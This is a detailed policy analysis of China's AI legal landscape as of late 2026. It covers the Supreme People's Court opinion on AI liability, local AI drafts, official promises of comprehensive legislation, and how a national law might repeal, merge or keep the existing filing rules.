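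Physical products such as self-driving cars can injure people directly, so they come under a different rule, product liability, which depends on whether the product was defective. *规则转译* (2026), by the law professor Sun Haoliang, lists the factors for judging a defect, which include the product's purpose, its capacity to learn by itself and how much control the user had. If a car only assists its driver, the driver and the maker or seller share liability according to their responsibility. They share it equally if a court cannot determine how responsible each one was, as the Tsinghua University professor Shen Weixing explained in China Central Television's *人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026).

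For chatbots and image generators, the court borrowed the "safe harbour" rule that protects online platforms. If a model produces content that damages someone's reputation or privacy, that person can notify the provider, giving identification and initial evidence. The provider becomes liable if it then fails to act promptly. In *China's Top Court Issues First AI Judicial Ruling Guidance*, Lv (2026) reports that Si Yanli of the court's research office defended the rule by arguing that providers can neither predict what users will enter nor review each result.

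This is hard to reconcile with Article 9 of the generative AI measures, which makes providers responsible as producers of content. The court treats the provider more like a platform that hosts other people's posts. The same false statement could therefore break the CAC's rules as soon as the model produces it, while the victim could get no compensation until after a notice. Both positions can stand, because one concerns duties to the regulator and the other concerns damages, but legislators drafting a general law would have to decide how far to align them.

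Stopping a model from repeating a statement is also harder than deleting a post, because the model may produce the same claim in different words. The opinion leaves judges to decide which measures are "necessary".

The protection has limits. During the drafting, members of the court's adjudication committee, its highest internal body, objected that companies should not profit without taking responsibility. The committee said that courts could still apply Article 1197 of the Civil Code, which makes a provider liable even without a notice if it knew or should have known of an infringement. The opinion has no provision on this, so the evidence for it comes from Jiang Peishan's account and an explanatory article by the drafters.

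Courts can now also help enforce duties that regulators had left weak. The 2022 algorithm rules forbade unreasonable price differences but set no penalty of their own. Under the opinion, a business that harms customers by using an algorithm to treat them unreasonably differently must compensate them. Consumers can claim punitive damages if a seller commits fraud by using AI to impersonate a celebrity.

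Copyright cases have their own rule on evidence. The copyright owner must first show that the AI generated the disputed content and that it is substantially similar to the owner's work. A developer that denies infringement must then produce evidence about its training data, its training process and how the model runs, according to Liu Yan's (2026) report on the court's press conference, *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件*. Companies have already had to collect some of this material for their generative AI service filings with the regulator, so those filings could later become evidence in court.

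Opinions differed too widely for the drafters to settle whether AI-generated work can have copyright or whether developers may train models on protected works without permission. For now, the court plans to guide judges with reference cases and answers to their questions. The court was more definite about personal data, saying that developers may generally train on information that is already lawfully public, within a reasonable scope, unless the person has expressly refused or the use would significantly affect them.

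### Open-source developers

The opinion is more lenient toward developers who give their software away. Courts should consider the licence's type and restrictions, the developer's safety work and how much the developer has disclosed, and grant an "appropriate" exemption from liability. If a developer releases some of the modules needed for AI software as free, open-source code and publicly explains their functions and safety risks, a court may also find the developer not liable for what others do with them.

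Shen gives the reason: the developer earns nothing from the release and cannot control what happens afterwards.

The exemption is much narrower than the one in the scholars' draft, which would have exempted free open-source AI from the entire law. The developer must disclose risks, and even then the court "may" excuse it but does not have to. The exemption covers only liability for infringement, not filing duties.

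In *最高院出台新规*, the lawyer You Yunting (2026) checked whether leading Chinese models would qualify. You Yunting found that the licences for DeepSeek-R1, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 on the model-sharing site Hugging Face each contained a short statement that the developer gave no guarantee and accepted no responsibility. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B had a longer disclaimer. None of the four described what the model was for or what could go wrong with it. You Yunting expected the companies to revise their terms soon.

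You may be too strict here. The opinion requires a public explanation but does not require it to be in the licence. Developers often describe a model's abilities and weaknesses in a separate technical report, and a judge could accept that as the explanation.

Two other doubts are more serious. It is unclear whether "some code modules", the wording of the specific rule, includes the complete sets of model weights that these companies release. The article is also in the part of the opinion on intellectual property, so a court might not apply it when someone uses an open model to defame a person. Fang Jianzhong (2026), a professor at Hangzhou Dianzi University, likewise wrote in *用司法为人工智能系牢“安全带”* that the limits of the exemption and the standard for fault still need to be more workable.

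### Copies of faces and voices

The rules on digital likenesses are the clearest part of the opinion. Unless a law provides otherwise, anyone who uses AI to create a recognisable digital copy of a person, and uses or publishes it without consent, infringes that person's rights. A separate sentence covers training a system on a person's voice without consent and generating speech that others can recognise as that person's.

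If the copy says something false or behaves badly and this lowers the public's opinion of the person, the person can also sue for damage to reputation. Close relatives can sue over an unauthorised copy of someone who has died. The drafters added this rule at the request of the adjudication committee, after a public debate about using AI to "resurrect" the dead.

Courts had already begun to move in this direction. According to Newsgd, the Beijing Internet Court ruled in April 2024, in the country's first case on an AI-generated voice, that copying an identifiable voice without consent could infringe the speaker's rights. The consent rule in the Deep Synthesis Provisions, by contrast, gave the person in the picture no obvious way to get compensation.

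A victim can also ask for an injunction before trial if waiting would cause damage that is hard to repair, as with a fake sexual video. The court can order the user to stop and the platform or AI provider to take the necessary measures. The Civil Code already provided for such injunctions, and the opinion explains how to use them against AI content.

### What the local drafts combine

While the national law remained in preparation, provinces and cities began to write general AI texts of their own. Shenzhen and Shanghai had passed the first ones in 2022, before large language models were widely known, and concentrated on helping the industry grow. Eight more drafts were under way by 17 October 2026, according to Outlook Weekly:

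| Place | Status in mid-October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Guangzhou | Revised draft due for its third reading |
| Jiangsu province; Nanjing, Suzhou, Wuxi and Xiamen | First reading under way or complete; second reading to follow |
| Guangdong province; Hangzhou | Published for comment between July and September; first reading expected soon |

None of the eight had yet become a binding regulation. All are about promoting AI or its industry, but they cover safety more fully than the 2022 texts did. As a group, they bring together security assessment, ethics review, algorithm filing and labelling, which companies otherwise have to look up in separate national rules.

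Several drafts also keep the Shenzhen and Shanghai regulations' approach to risk. High-risk uses need an assessment beforehand and continued warnings, while medium- and low-risk uses need only disclosure beforehand and checks afterwards. The Nanjing and Hangzhou drafts allow limited trials of new technology whose risks are uncertain.

Some duties go beyond current national rules. Jiangsu's draft would require AI providers to explain certain algorithmic decisions in public administration, health care, finance and justice when an affected person asks. Hangzhou's draft would require algorithm providers to assess fairness and explain the basic principles and limits of their systems to users. It also seeks to prevent employers from using AI as a pretext for malicious layoffs, and would have the government monitor AI's effects on jobs.

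Hangzhou's draft is also the first in the country with a separate chapter on open source, covering licences, compliance and a possible foundation, as Huang Jiahuan (2026) reported in *首次将“开源开放”设为独立章节*. The draft would test a more flexible approach to copyright in training data, one of the two questions the Supreme People's Court could not agree on. The city's development and reform commission wrote the draft, which helps explain why so much of it concerns computing power, data and new kinds of business.

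Wen Yuheng, an associate professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, told Outlook that the similar safety provisions reflect a consensus among local lawmakers that could inform national legislation. The drafts show that one text can include the existing procedures without rewriting them. They also show which problems officials in leading AI centres consider urgent.

The eight local drafts are weaker evidence that a national law would keep the present system. A city cannot abolish a filing that the CAC operates nationwide, so local drafters had to include the existing procedures, whatever they thought of them. The NPC Standing Committee could merge algorithm filing with generative AI service filing, or drop one of them. The drafts also come from only four coastal provinces, all with large technology industries, and may not reflect what poorer regions want.

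A provincial congress has wider powers over licences and fines than a ministry, so a local regulation in Jiangsu could in principle give a filing duty a firmer legal basis than the CAC's rules do. But if several provinces did this in different ways, a company with users across the country would face a new set of overlapping rules. The experts and local officials whom Outlook interviewed wanted national legislation to settle governance across regions, citizens' rights and responsibility for harm. They also wanted it to state that AI has no legal personality and that people remain responsible for what it does.

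## The 2026 announcement and what followed

The State Council made its promise in May 2026, and the legislature, the Justice Ministry and the NDRC also made official statements on AI legislation between March and November. By early December, however, the government had published no draft and named no drafting body, and no AI bill had come before the NPC Standing Committee.

| Date | Speaker or document | What was promised | Form mentioned |
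|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Zhao Leji, head of the NPC Standing Committee | Strengthen research on legislation | None |
| March | Justice Minister He Rong | Speed up research on legislation | None |
| 11 May | State Council plan | Speed up legislation | "Comprehensive legislation", with narrower legislation |
| 11 May | Standing Committee plan | Research and drafting, with review "as circumstances allow" | "Legislative projects" |
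| 27 May | Vice-minister of justice Wu Zeng | Speed up "studying and advancing" legislation | "Comprehensive legislation" |
| 31 July | NDRC spokesperson Jiang Yi | Speed up the legislative process | "AI law", in two news reports |
| 3 November | NDRC official Wang Ruomeng | Speed up legislation | "Foundational, comprehensive legislation", with narrower legislation |

### The signals in March

The first signals came at the annual session of the full congress. Zhao Leji presented the Standing Committee's work report on 9 March and said the committee would "strengthen research on legislation in artificial intelligence and other sectors", in China Daily's English wording (*Top legislature supports reform, development through quality legislation*, 2026). In the same passage, Zhao named 32 laws that the committee would make or revise, but he mentioned AI only as a subject for research.

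An annex to the report, however, counts the AI law among 50 projects already included in a legislative plan. Deputies had submitted five bills for such a law at the 2025 session, some under titles such as "AI management law". Whoever compiled the annex probably took the Standing Committee's general wording on the "healthy development" of AI to cover an AI law.

Xu Anbiao, a member of the Standing Committee, told Global Times (2026) that AI legislation was a new challenge for China and a difficult problem worldwide, and that lawmakers needed to balance regulating AI with protecting its development. Justice Minister He Rong sounded more urgent, promising during the session to speed up research on AI legislation "this year", Caixin reports. Both He Rong and Zhao were still talking about research, and neither promised a draft.

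### What the State Council's plan commits to

The State Council's plan of 11 May covers AI in one long sentence, which Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026) quotes. In it, the State Council promises to improve AI governance and speed up "comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of AI" (人工智能健康发展综合性立法). It also promises faster work on legislation for what all AI depends on (data, computing power, algorithms, property rights, cybersecurity and supply chain security) and on rules for key uses of AI. In the 2025 plan, it had promised only to "advance" legislative work, so both the faster pace and the word "comprehensive" were new.

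Translations differ on one item in the list, 产权, which literally means "property rights". National Law Review translates it as "intellectual property rights", which suggests rules on copyright and patents. MLex has "data property rights", which suggests rules on who may own and sell data. The State Council may have meant both kinds of rights.

The main phrase, "comprehensive legislation", is no more specific about form than the 2025 wording. It could still mean one law, several laws or even a regulation that the State Council issues by itself.

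The sentence on AI comes in the plan's introduction, before the lists of projects, and AI is in none of those lists. The first list has 14 bills to submit to the Standing Committee in 2026, each with a named drafting body. Another 28 bills are in preparation, and 24 administrative regulations are due to be made or revised.

The draft AI law was on the list of bills in preparation in 2023 and 2024. It disappeared from the list in 2025, along with the pharmacist law. The pharmacist law returned in 2026, but the AI law did not. The 2026 wording is more ambitious than the old entry, but AI legislation has a weaker formal place in the plan than it had in 2024.

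Several listed projects do touch on the narrower subjects:

| Subject | Related project in the same plan | Drafting body | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Revised measures on internet information services | CAC, industry and police ministries | Regulation due in 2026 |
| Supply chain security | Regulations on the security of industrial and supply chains | Justice Ministry and China Law Society | Regulation due in 2026 |
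| Cybersecurity | Regulations on graded protection of networks | Not named | In preparation |
| Property rights | Revised implementing regulations for the Copyright Law | Not named | In preparation |
| Key uses | Amended Road Traffic Safety Law | Police ministry | Bill due in 2026 |
| Data and computing power | No project with a matching title | – | – |

The plan does not describe any of these as AI projects, and most of them would be needed without AI. The revised measures on internet information services could still matter a great deal to AI companies, because the 2022 algorithm rules and the Deep Synthesis Provisions both govern such services. As an administrative regulation, the measures could give the filing duties in those rules a firmer legal basis than a department rule can.

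The State Council addressed the plan to the provinces and to all its ministries and agencies, and the party also approved it, according to Table.Media's *State Council* (2026). The promise therefore has political weight, but no ministry is publicly responsible for carrying it out. The plan also allows unlisted projects, including those that the party leadership assigns or that the country urgently needs to develop "new productive forces", an official term for growth based on advanced technology. An AI bill could be added on either ground.

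### What the Standing Committee's plan commits to

The Standing Committee put AI among its preparatory projects and did not call the legislation "comprehensive". The committee's plan lists six new laws and 16 revisions as preparatory projects, then adds four subjects without giving titles for the laws: the tax and fiscal system, support for agriculture, cyberbullying and the healthy development of AI.

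The plan does not name the bodies responsible for researching and drafting these projects. An instruction to draft goes further than the research Zhao had promised in March, but the committee had already given the same instruction on AI in 2024 and 2025. A review "as circumstances allow" (视情) could come late or not at all.

Neither plan therefore contains an AI bill or sets a date for one. Xinhua's English summary of the two plans mentioned 12 projects but not AI. The editors may simply have chosen what they thought foreign readers would want to know, but it would have been odd to omit an AI bill due within months.

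A bill with a low place in the committee's plan can still progress quickly. The revision of the lawyers law was also a preparatory project, yet legislators were reviewing a draft by 25 August, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) on that day's session. They also gave a second reading to a revised National Defence Mobilisation Law, which the committee's plan does not name. Both bills were on the State Council's list of 14, with named drafters, but AI was not on the list. That list seems to have been a better guide than the committee's plan to which bills would advance in 2026.

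Cyberbullying is a closer comparison, because the Standing Committee's plan did not name a law on it and the State Council's lists did not include one. The CAC still published a draft law on 29 July, 11 weeks after the plans came out. AsiaOne's *China releases draft cyberbullying law covering AI-enabled abuse* (2026) reports that the draft covers abuse carried out with AI. The government can evidently publish a draft law within a few months even if the plans did not name it. However, cyberbullying is a much narrower subject than AI and falls largely within the work of one regulator.

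### The Justice Ministry in May

Wu Zeng repeated the State Council's promise more cautiously at a press conference on 27 May. Huanqiu quotes the ministry as planning to "speed up studying and advancing" (加快研究推进) comprehensive AI legislation, as well as legislation on the low-altitude economy, which covers businesses such as drone delivery. In English, Xinhua's *China to Refine AI-related Legal Framework* (2026) and MLex's *China's justice ministry, top court step up AI legislative push* (2026) made the work sound further along, because they reported that the ministry would speed up the legislation without mentioning further study.

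Wu was more definite about other projects, saying, for example, that the ministry would "formulate" regulations on a unified national market, which were already on the State Council's list. Wu also praised the "small, fast and nimble" lawmaking of recent years, the method Wang Hongyu had recommended for AI in 2024. The government had not abandoned that method when it began to promise comprehensive legislation.

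At the same press conference, Liu Guixiang of the Supreme People's Court said that courts would develop rules on data rights, data transactions and AI-generated content over the next five years. The court issued its opinion on AI disputes just over three months later. It could act quickly because it did not need a vote in the legislature.

### Did the NDRC promise an "AI Law" in July?

On 31 July, several news outlets reported that the NDRC would speed up an AI law. This would have been more specific than anything in the May plans, but the reports differ in what they attribute to Jiang Yi, the commission's spokesperson:

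- IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026) puts "AI Law" in its headline, inside the marks that Chinese uses for the title of a law. The article below the headline does not mention a law.
- Securities Times' *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* (2026) has the phrase in the body of the report as well. According to its account, the commission "will speed up the legislative process for the AI law", without title marks.
- 信報, the Hong Kong Economic Journal, also attributes the promise to Jiang in its text and adds that the commission wants to improve the "key institutional framework".
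- MLex's *China targets AI infrastructure bottlenecks, pushes AI law under new 5-year plan* (2026) has "AI law" in the headline but "artificial intelligence legislation" in the text.

Two outlets report that Jiang spoke of an "AI law", and Jiang probably did. Both were paraphrasing, though, and the Chinese terms for "AI law" (人工智能法) and "AI legislation" (人工智能立法) differ by only one character, so a reporter could have shortened the longer term. Even if the reports are exact, Jiang may have used "AI law" as shorthand for whatever legislation eventually emerges. None of the reports mentions a draft or a deadline.

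The promise came with little detail because Jiang made it in a general briefing on the economy, at the end of a list of plans for AI, after basic research, testing centres for new applications and support for start-ups. Jiang also spoke of building systems to monitor AI risks, give early warning and respond to emergencies, and of dealing with AI's effects on jobs and incomes. A law could include those plans, but the commission could begin most of them without one.

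### "Foundational" legislation in November

Wang Ruomeng, deputy head of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, gave the fullest description of the project on 3 November. Caixin reports that the government would first sum up China's experience in governing AI and speed up "foundational, comprehensive" legislation, which would form the "four beams and eight pillars" of a system of AI laws and regulations. The expression comes from traditional building and refers to the frame that holds up a house.

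Wang said the government would also speed up legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and key uses, and set safety standards and ethical rules for every stage of an AI system's life. Property rights, cybersecurity and supply chains, which were in the May plan, are missing from Caixin's account. Wang's list was open-ended, so their absence probably does not mean the government has dropped them.

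The main new word was "foundational". It allows for an NPC body to organise the drafting, but Wang did not mention the NPC.

### The position in early December

No official draft of an AI law is public. An internal text may exist, since the Standing Committee has asked for drafting three years in a row, but no official has confirmed one. Scholars have continued to write their own drafts. Caixin reported in October that a group at Zhejiang University had published one, which, like the earlier expert drafts, has no official status.

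It is also unclear who is writing the official text. The NDRC is the most likely drafter on the public evidence, because it made the last two statements and Securities Times presents the AI law as one of its own next steps. The Justice Ministry has promised to study and advance the legislation, which could mean either leading the work or reviewing another body's draft. The CAC has the most experience of writing AI rules, but it made none of the main statements about the comprehensive legislation. A joint draft is also quite possible, since the State Council assigned four agencies to draft the financial law.

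The choice of drafter would affect the law, because the NDRC is mainly concerned with growth and the CAC with content and security. The NDRC's prominence is evidence that the law would do more to promote the industry than the CAC's rules have, but it is weak evidence, because the NDRC holds regular press conferences on the economy and AI would come up there whoever was drafting the law.

Xinhua's account of the bills before the Standing Committee's August session includes no AI bill. On 4 November, the day after Wang's statement, the committee's leaders heard reports on the bills before the next session, which closed on 6 November. Xinhua's *Chinese legislators hear reports on bill deliberations* (2026) lists no AI bill among them.

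The legislators did vote on one AI matter that day, ratifying an agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) on the close of the session. This international agreement is separate from the promised domestic legislation.

The committee can act quickly once it has a bill. At the same session, it adopted the law against cross-border corruption 73 days after the law's first reading on 25 August. The legislature has not yet received an AI bill, so the main delay so far has been in producing one.

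The Standing Committee met in December last year and will probably meet in December 2026 too. Even if an AI bill appeared at that meeting, it would be very unlikely to pass before the end of the year. Bills usually have three readings at separate sessions, which have recently been about two months apart, so this one would pass in spring 2027 at the earliest. A law on such a broad and disputed subject could easily take longer.

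### One law, or a framework with other laws beside it

The official statements can be read in two main ways. Under the first reading, China would pass a single AI law containing most of the important rules, including those on training data, liability and high-risk uses. Under the second, it would pass a general law that sets common principles and procedures and leaves much of the detail to other laws and regulations.

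The evidence for a single law comes mostly from its name. Jiang reportedly spoke of "the AI law", the annex to the March report lists an AI law, and the State Council used that title in 2023 and 2024. But the title would fit a framework law equally well, since China's Cybersecurity Law has many separate regulations under and beside it. These references make a statute more likely than an administrative regulation, but they don't show how much the statute would contain.

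The structure of the official promises is better evidence. In both May and November, the government listed work on data, computing power, algorithms and key uses separately from comprehensive legislation. It would have had little reason to do this if it intended one law to settle all these subjects. Wang's image of beams and pillars also suggests a frame that other rules would fill in.

The second reading therefore seems considerably more likely, though it leaves open which part would come first. Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told Legal Daily in July that China's approach was to make rules field by field and adopt a unified AI law once conditions were ripe. In his view, the timing depends on how well lawmakers understand the technology, its industrial uses and how current regulation works. Dai Xin of Peking University put more emphasis on building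 a general framework but did not say when it should be in place.

So far, narrower legislation has progressed further than the general AI law. In August, legislators considered a draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law that has a separate chapter on autonomous vehicles. If they adopt it before an AI bill appears, the drafters of the general law will have to accommodate a statute that already governs one of the most dangerous uses of AI.

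## Replace, merge or keep: what a law could do to the existing rules

A national AI law could repeal the existing rules and set its own duties instead. It could merge them, along with their filings, into a single procedure, or it could keep them in force under general principles. It could also combine these approaches, for example by merging the filings, leaving the labelling measures alone and replacing the weak clauses on delivery workers. There is no official draft, so the consequences of each choice have to be inferred from general law and from how earlier Chinese statutes treated existing rules.

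### Repealing the rules

Even if an AI law covered the same subject, the existing rules would remain in effect until a public body expressly repealed them. The 2022 algorithm rules, for example, are based on the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, all of which would still be in force.

Chinese laws usually repeal older laws by name in their final article and leave lower-ranking rules to the bodies that issued them. Article 42 of the Foreign Investment Law, in force since 1 January 2020, repealed three older laws on joint ventures and foreign-owned companies. The State Council's implementing regulation, effective the same day, repealed the regulations that had implemented those three laws. It also provides that the new law and regulation prevail over any other older rule on foreign investment that is inconsistent with them.

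China has no earlier AI statute to repeal, so an AI law might contain no repeal clause. The CAC and the ministries that issued the existing rules with it would then have to repeal those rules, probably through a joint order. If they were slow, companies would face two sets of duties, and the new law would override the old rules only where the two conflicted. Repealing the old rules too early would remove some duties for a time, since the labelling measures, for instance, depend on a duty in the Deep Synthesis Provisions.

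The Civil Code is the broadest precedent. Article 1260 repealed nine laws on 1 January 2021, including those on contracts, property, marriage and tort liability, but the Code kept much of their content in revised form. The notice rule for online platforms, which the Supreme People's Court has now extended to chatbots, grew from one article in the Tort Liability Law to four in the Code. The court also reviewed 591 of its own interpretations and related documents, repealing 116, revising 111 and keeping 364 unchanged. An AI law could likewise formally repeal every existing rule without much changing what companies do.

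Services that have already filed would need a transitional clause. Under Article 104 of the Legislation Law, new rules do not normally apply to past conduct, so a company would not become an offender for having launched lawfully in 2025. But the new law would govern the service's continued operation from the day it took effect. The drafters would have to decide whether an old filing number still counted, and for how long. The Foreign Investment Law let existing companies keep their old form of organisation for five years, but that is a very long time for a language model, which its developer may replace within months. Recognising an old filing until the next substantial change to the model would fit the technology better.

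The filings' uncertain legal status also affects whether companies could claim compensation. Under Article 8 of the Administrative Licensing Law, an agency that withdraws a licence because the underlying law has changed must compensate the holder for property losses. Officially, a generative AI filing is not a licence, so a company that had paid for months of testing would probably have no such claim.

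### Merging the filings

The case for merging the existing rules starts with their overlap. Wang Yi, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argues in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开* (2026) that China's scattered AI rules lack a common purpose, so they leave some matters unregulated while regulators supervise others twice. Wang proposes a dedicated AI law built around public trust. Even without a unifying purpose, though, a law could reduce the double supervision by requiring companies to submit each piece of information only once.

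The Foreign Investment Law did almost exactly this. From 2016, most foreign-invested companies had to file their creation and later changes with the commerce authorities under the commerce ministry's own interim measures. Article 34 of the law replaced this filing with reports through the ordinary company registration system. It limits the reports to what is necessary and forbids officials to ask for information they can get from another department. The commerce ministry and the market regulator repealed the old filing measures on the day the law took effect.

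This seems the closest precedent for the AI filings, because a statute ended a filing based on a department rule. The comparison is limited because the commerce ministry was collecting facts about ownership and investment, while officials who handle a generative AI filing also judge test results. A rule against requesting the same information twice would spare a company from describing its service in two or three places, but the company would still have to test its model.

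A merged procedure would need common rules on who files, when they file and what officials decide, because the present procedures differ on each point. Timing is the hardest to settle. A company with a new system for ranking videos can launch it before filing today, and would have to wait if everyone had to file first. But regulators could no longer stop a bad model before the public uses it if everyone were allowed to file after launch. Drafters could keep both deadlines inside one procedure, though the merger might then add little beyond a shared website and a single filing number.

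A statute could also settle whether the filing is a licence. Where companies have to wait for approval, the law could explicitly create a licence and give applicants the rights that come with one. It could require officials to accept any complete filing where they only need a record. Either change would help companies, even if the tests stayed the same.

In *人工智能立法* (2024), Xu Wei and Zhang Limei of Chongqing University of Posts and Telecommunications proposed a law with a general part covering all AI, followed by specific parts. They wanted to address five faults they saw in China's approach, including an unclear choice of regulator and rigid methods of regulation. This structure would suit a merger well, because chatbots and delivery algorithms could share definitions and procedures while keeping different duties. It would also slow revision. The CAC and its partner ministries can now rewrite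 a chatbot rule themselves, but only the legislature could amend it once it was a chapter of a law.

### Putting a law above the rules

If the law were simply added above the existing rules, nearly all of them would continue from the first day. Each would remain valid where it was consistent with the law. The law would override any rule that clearly contradicted it, but the rule would formally remain until the agencies or the State Council removed it. Until then, a court could decline to apply it in a particular case.

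The difficult cases are those in which the law does not address an existing duty. For example, it might require providers of high-risk AI to file and not mention anyone else. The CAC could argue that its existing filing requirements supplement the law. A company with a low-risk product could reply that the legislature had decided who must file and that a ministry may not add to the list. The outcome would depend on the law's wording. A clause preserving duties under "other relevant state provisions" would help the CAC, and one limiting filing to cases set by "laws and administrative regulations" would help the company. Application registration would be especially open to challenge because it rests only on notices. A company that sues over an official decision can ask the court to review a notice behind it, but not a department rule.

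Drafters can avoid most of this uncertainty by authorising the rules they want to keep. Chinese statutes often require a named agency to write "specific measures" on a subject. Such a clause would let the CAC reissue its filing rules with clear legal authority. The law could also create licences or heavy fines that a ministry cannot create on its own, and leave the details to the CAC.

The Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 June 2017 and repealed nothing. Article 31 of the original text required the State Council to define "critical information infrastructure", meaning networks whose failure would seriously harm the country, and to decide how operators must protect them. The law also required a graded protection system for networks in general, and the police ministry's 2007 measures on that system stayed in use.

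The Personal Information Protection Law, in force since 1 November 2021, also did not repeal any earlier law. Article 62 requires the CAC to coordinate the writing of specific rules on small data handlers, sensitive information, facial recognition and AI. The facial recognition measures of 2025 are one result, so China already has an AI rule that a statute called for.

Both precedents show that supporting rules can take years, despite the usual one-year deadline. The State Council's regulation on critical infrastructure took effect in September 2021, more than four years after the Cybersecurity Law. The State Council's 2026 plan still lists the regulations on graded protection as "in preparation". An AI law might face shorter delays because most of its supporting rules already exist, but rules on any new subject could take years.

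### What Zhi and Dai want from a law

Zhi Zhenfeng gave Legal Daily two reasons for leaving a unified law until later. He said AI is used in such different ways that a law covering all of them may be reduced to empty principles. He also said court cases, local legislation and trial schemes can first provide examples for national lawmakers.

Over the next three to five years, Zhi would improve algorithm filing, transparency duties and security assessment. "At the right time", Zhi would also raise them from department rules to a higher legal rank, so that they carry more authority and work better in practice. Zhi lists these changes after rules on the ownership and trading of data, whose absence Zhi thinks holds the industry back most, and before clearer liability for developers, providers and users.

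The State Council could raise the filings in rank without an AI law, by putting them in an administrative regulation such as the revised measures on internet information services. English-language readers could easily miss this option because China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), a set of excerpts from the same interview, describes the filings as moving up from "administrative regulations to higher-level legislation". The Chinese text refers to department rules, but the English, read literally, means that only a statute could raise the filings in rank.

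Dai Xin, in the same interview, proposed a law that sets up a two-layer framework. One layer would set out the social values and interests that everyone in the AI industry must take into account. The other would specify which body decides each matter and by what procedure. Dai also wants the law to set a minimum level of safety, leave companies some room for trial and error, and give them clear routes to compliance for data, models and applications.

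The layer on decisions would probably matter more to companies. They currently do not know who decides how much fine-tuning turns a registered application into a service that needs its own filing, or where to appeal when a filing stalls. A law could settle both questions in a few articles without mentioning any particular technology, and the CAC's rules could stay in force under it. The layer on values could resemble the AI article in the Cybersecurity Law, which imposes no specific duties.

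The two scholars disagree less than it may appear, because Zhi is mainly discussing the order of work and Dai the content of the eventual law. A short law of the kind Dai describes could authorise the filings Zhi discusses, which would raise their legal rank. Zhong reports an early consensus among scholars that China should not expect to pass an all-embracing law in a single step. Even scholars who want a dedicated AI law soon could accept that, if the law left enough to later rules.

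### The Zhejiang University draft

The newest expert draft proposes a much more elaborate law. Four institutes at or linked to Zhejiang University in Hangzhou released it on 24 September 2026, and it drew wider press coverage in October. According to Red Star News' *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布* (2026), it has eight chapters and 99 articles, which the drafters cut from 174 in five rounds of revision over almost half a year. They visited more than 20 AI and internet companies and exchanged views with ministries. The drafters were also working on two local bills for Hangzhou, including the city's AI bill, so similarities between the national proposal and Hangzhou's draft are weak evidence that two groups independently reached the same conclusion.

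Scholars told Caixin that the draft responds to three complaints from companies: they have to prove compliance repeatedly, there are too many steps before launch, and the burden on small and medium-sized firms is heavy. Its main tool is matching the amount of supervision to the system and the job. Sun Xiaoxia, who heads the university's institute for digital law and presented the draft, calls this the fit between ability, judgement and task.

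| What regulators grade | Levels | Examples of what they consider |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to act | Assisted processing, limited automation, high automation, autonomous execution | Independence, access to tools, power to change digital or physical surroundings |
| Maturity of judgement | Basic, ordinary, fairly high, highly controlled | Accuracy, knowing when it may be wrong, spotting unusual inputs, human takeover |
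| Effect of the task | Low, ordinary, high | Severity of harm, number of people, whether the result can be reversed |

The draft presumes that a task has a high effect if it touches life and health, personal freedom, dignity, equal opportunity, major property, education and employment, social security, justice and law enforcement, or public safety. It presumes the same of any task that may significantly affect many people. The draft also bans some uses of AI, whatever their level.

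Sun's usual example is medicine. A system can search thousands of scans faster than any doctor and still reason badly about a rare disease. It is suited only to the searching, and a hospital that also relies on it for the reasoning creates the risk. Under the draft, the hospital could keep the system and give it simpler work.

A company would have to assess the fit for a specific version, use and environment, and repeat the assessment when the system or the task changes. Companies now have to file when their service can influence public opinion, even if it only polishes letters. A test based on fit could exempt many such services from heavy review while covering factory or hospital systems that no filing covers today.

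Sun explained the thinking behind this in a June 2026 essay, *中國人工智能立法*. Sun objects to the EU's AI Act because it sorts systems mainly by field of use and possible harm to rights. Sun expects such a law to be too strict on immature systems and too lenient on highly autonomous ones that work across fields. The essay also sorts fields into four groups. Courts and schools should put human judgement before efficiency, and medicine and driving should demand both ability and judgement. Finance and public administration should put fairness and audits first. Media and industry may put efficiency first, as long as they respect copyright, truthfulness and workers' rights.

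That last group would be a sharp break with current practice. The CAC gives public chatbots its most demanding review because of what they might write, whereas Sun would regulate content relatively lightly. The CAC seems unlikely to give up control of content for the sake of a theory about fit. The clause on tasks that affect large numbers of people could let it keep popular chatbots in the strictest class.

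The draft's approach would also burden companies. Four levels of ability, four of judgement and three of effect give 48 possible combinations, and a company might have to reclassify its product after every important update. A large developer has staff for that, but for a small firm, one filing that stays valid could well be cheaper than repeated assessments. Sun acknowledges that the drafters still have to work out how to test maturity of judgement, how large a mismatch must be to count, and how the results should affect liability in court.

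### Objections to a general law

Critics worry that a law could be too vague or too rigid. Zhi fears a law so broad that it has little substance, while Sun fears one with fixed classes that technology will outgrow. Several experts whom Zhong interviewed described the problem as a Collingridge dilemma, an idea from the philosophy of technology. In this dilemma, a government can easily change a technology's course early on, when it cannot foresee the harm, but changing course is very difficult by the time the harm is clear.

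The usual way to keep a law from being too rigid or too vague is to divide the content between the law and lower-ranking rules. The law can set out who decides, what rights people have and how they can appeal, since these should not change with each new AI model. The lower-ranking rules can contain the lists, thresholds and test scores. This deals well with rigidity, but it prevents vagueness only if those rules are issued on time, and the history of the Cybersecurity Law gives reason to doubt that they would be. Drafters could reduce this risk by stating that existing rules apply until new ones replace them.

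A statute could also bring much heavier penalties. Fines under the Personal Information Protection Law reach 50 million yuan or 5 percent of the previous year's turnover, and both older expert drafts proposed similar maximums for AI. Zhong quotes Li Shiliang, an NPC deputy who heads the Sichuan lawyers' association, as saying that curbing abuses requires tougher legal responsibility for those who develop and control AI. The objection is that such fines could frighten small firms away. Wang Yi notes that critics say the EU's strict classes make it harder for small firms to innovate.

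Two facts weaken the objection. Regulators can already take an app off the market, which may hurt a small firm more than any fine. The Administrative Penalty Law also lets agencies waive punishment for a first breach if the consequences are minor and the company corrects it promptly. The cost of proving compliance is probably a greater risk to small firms than fines are, and even a law with modest fines could raise that cost.

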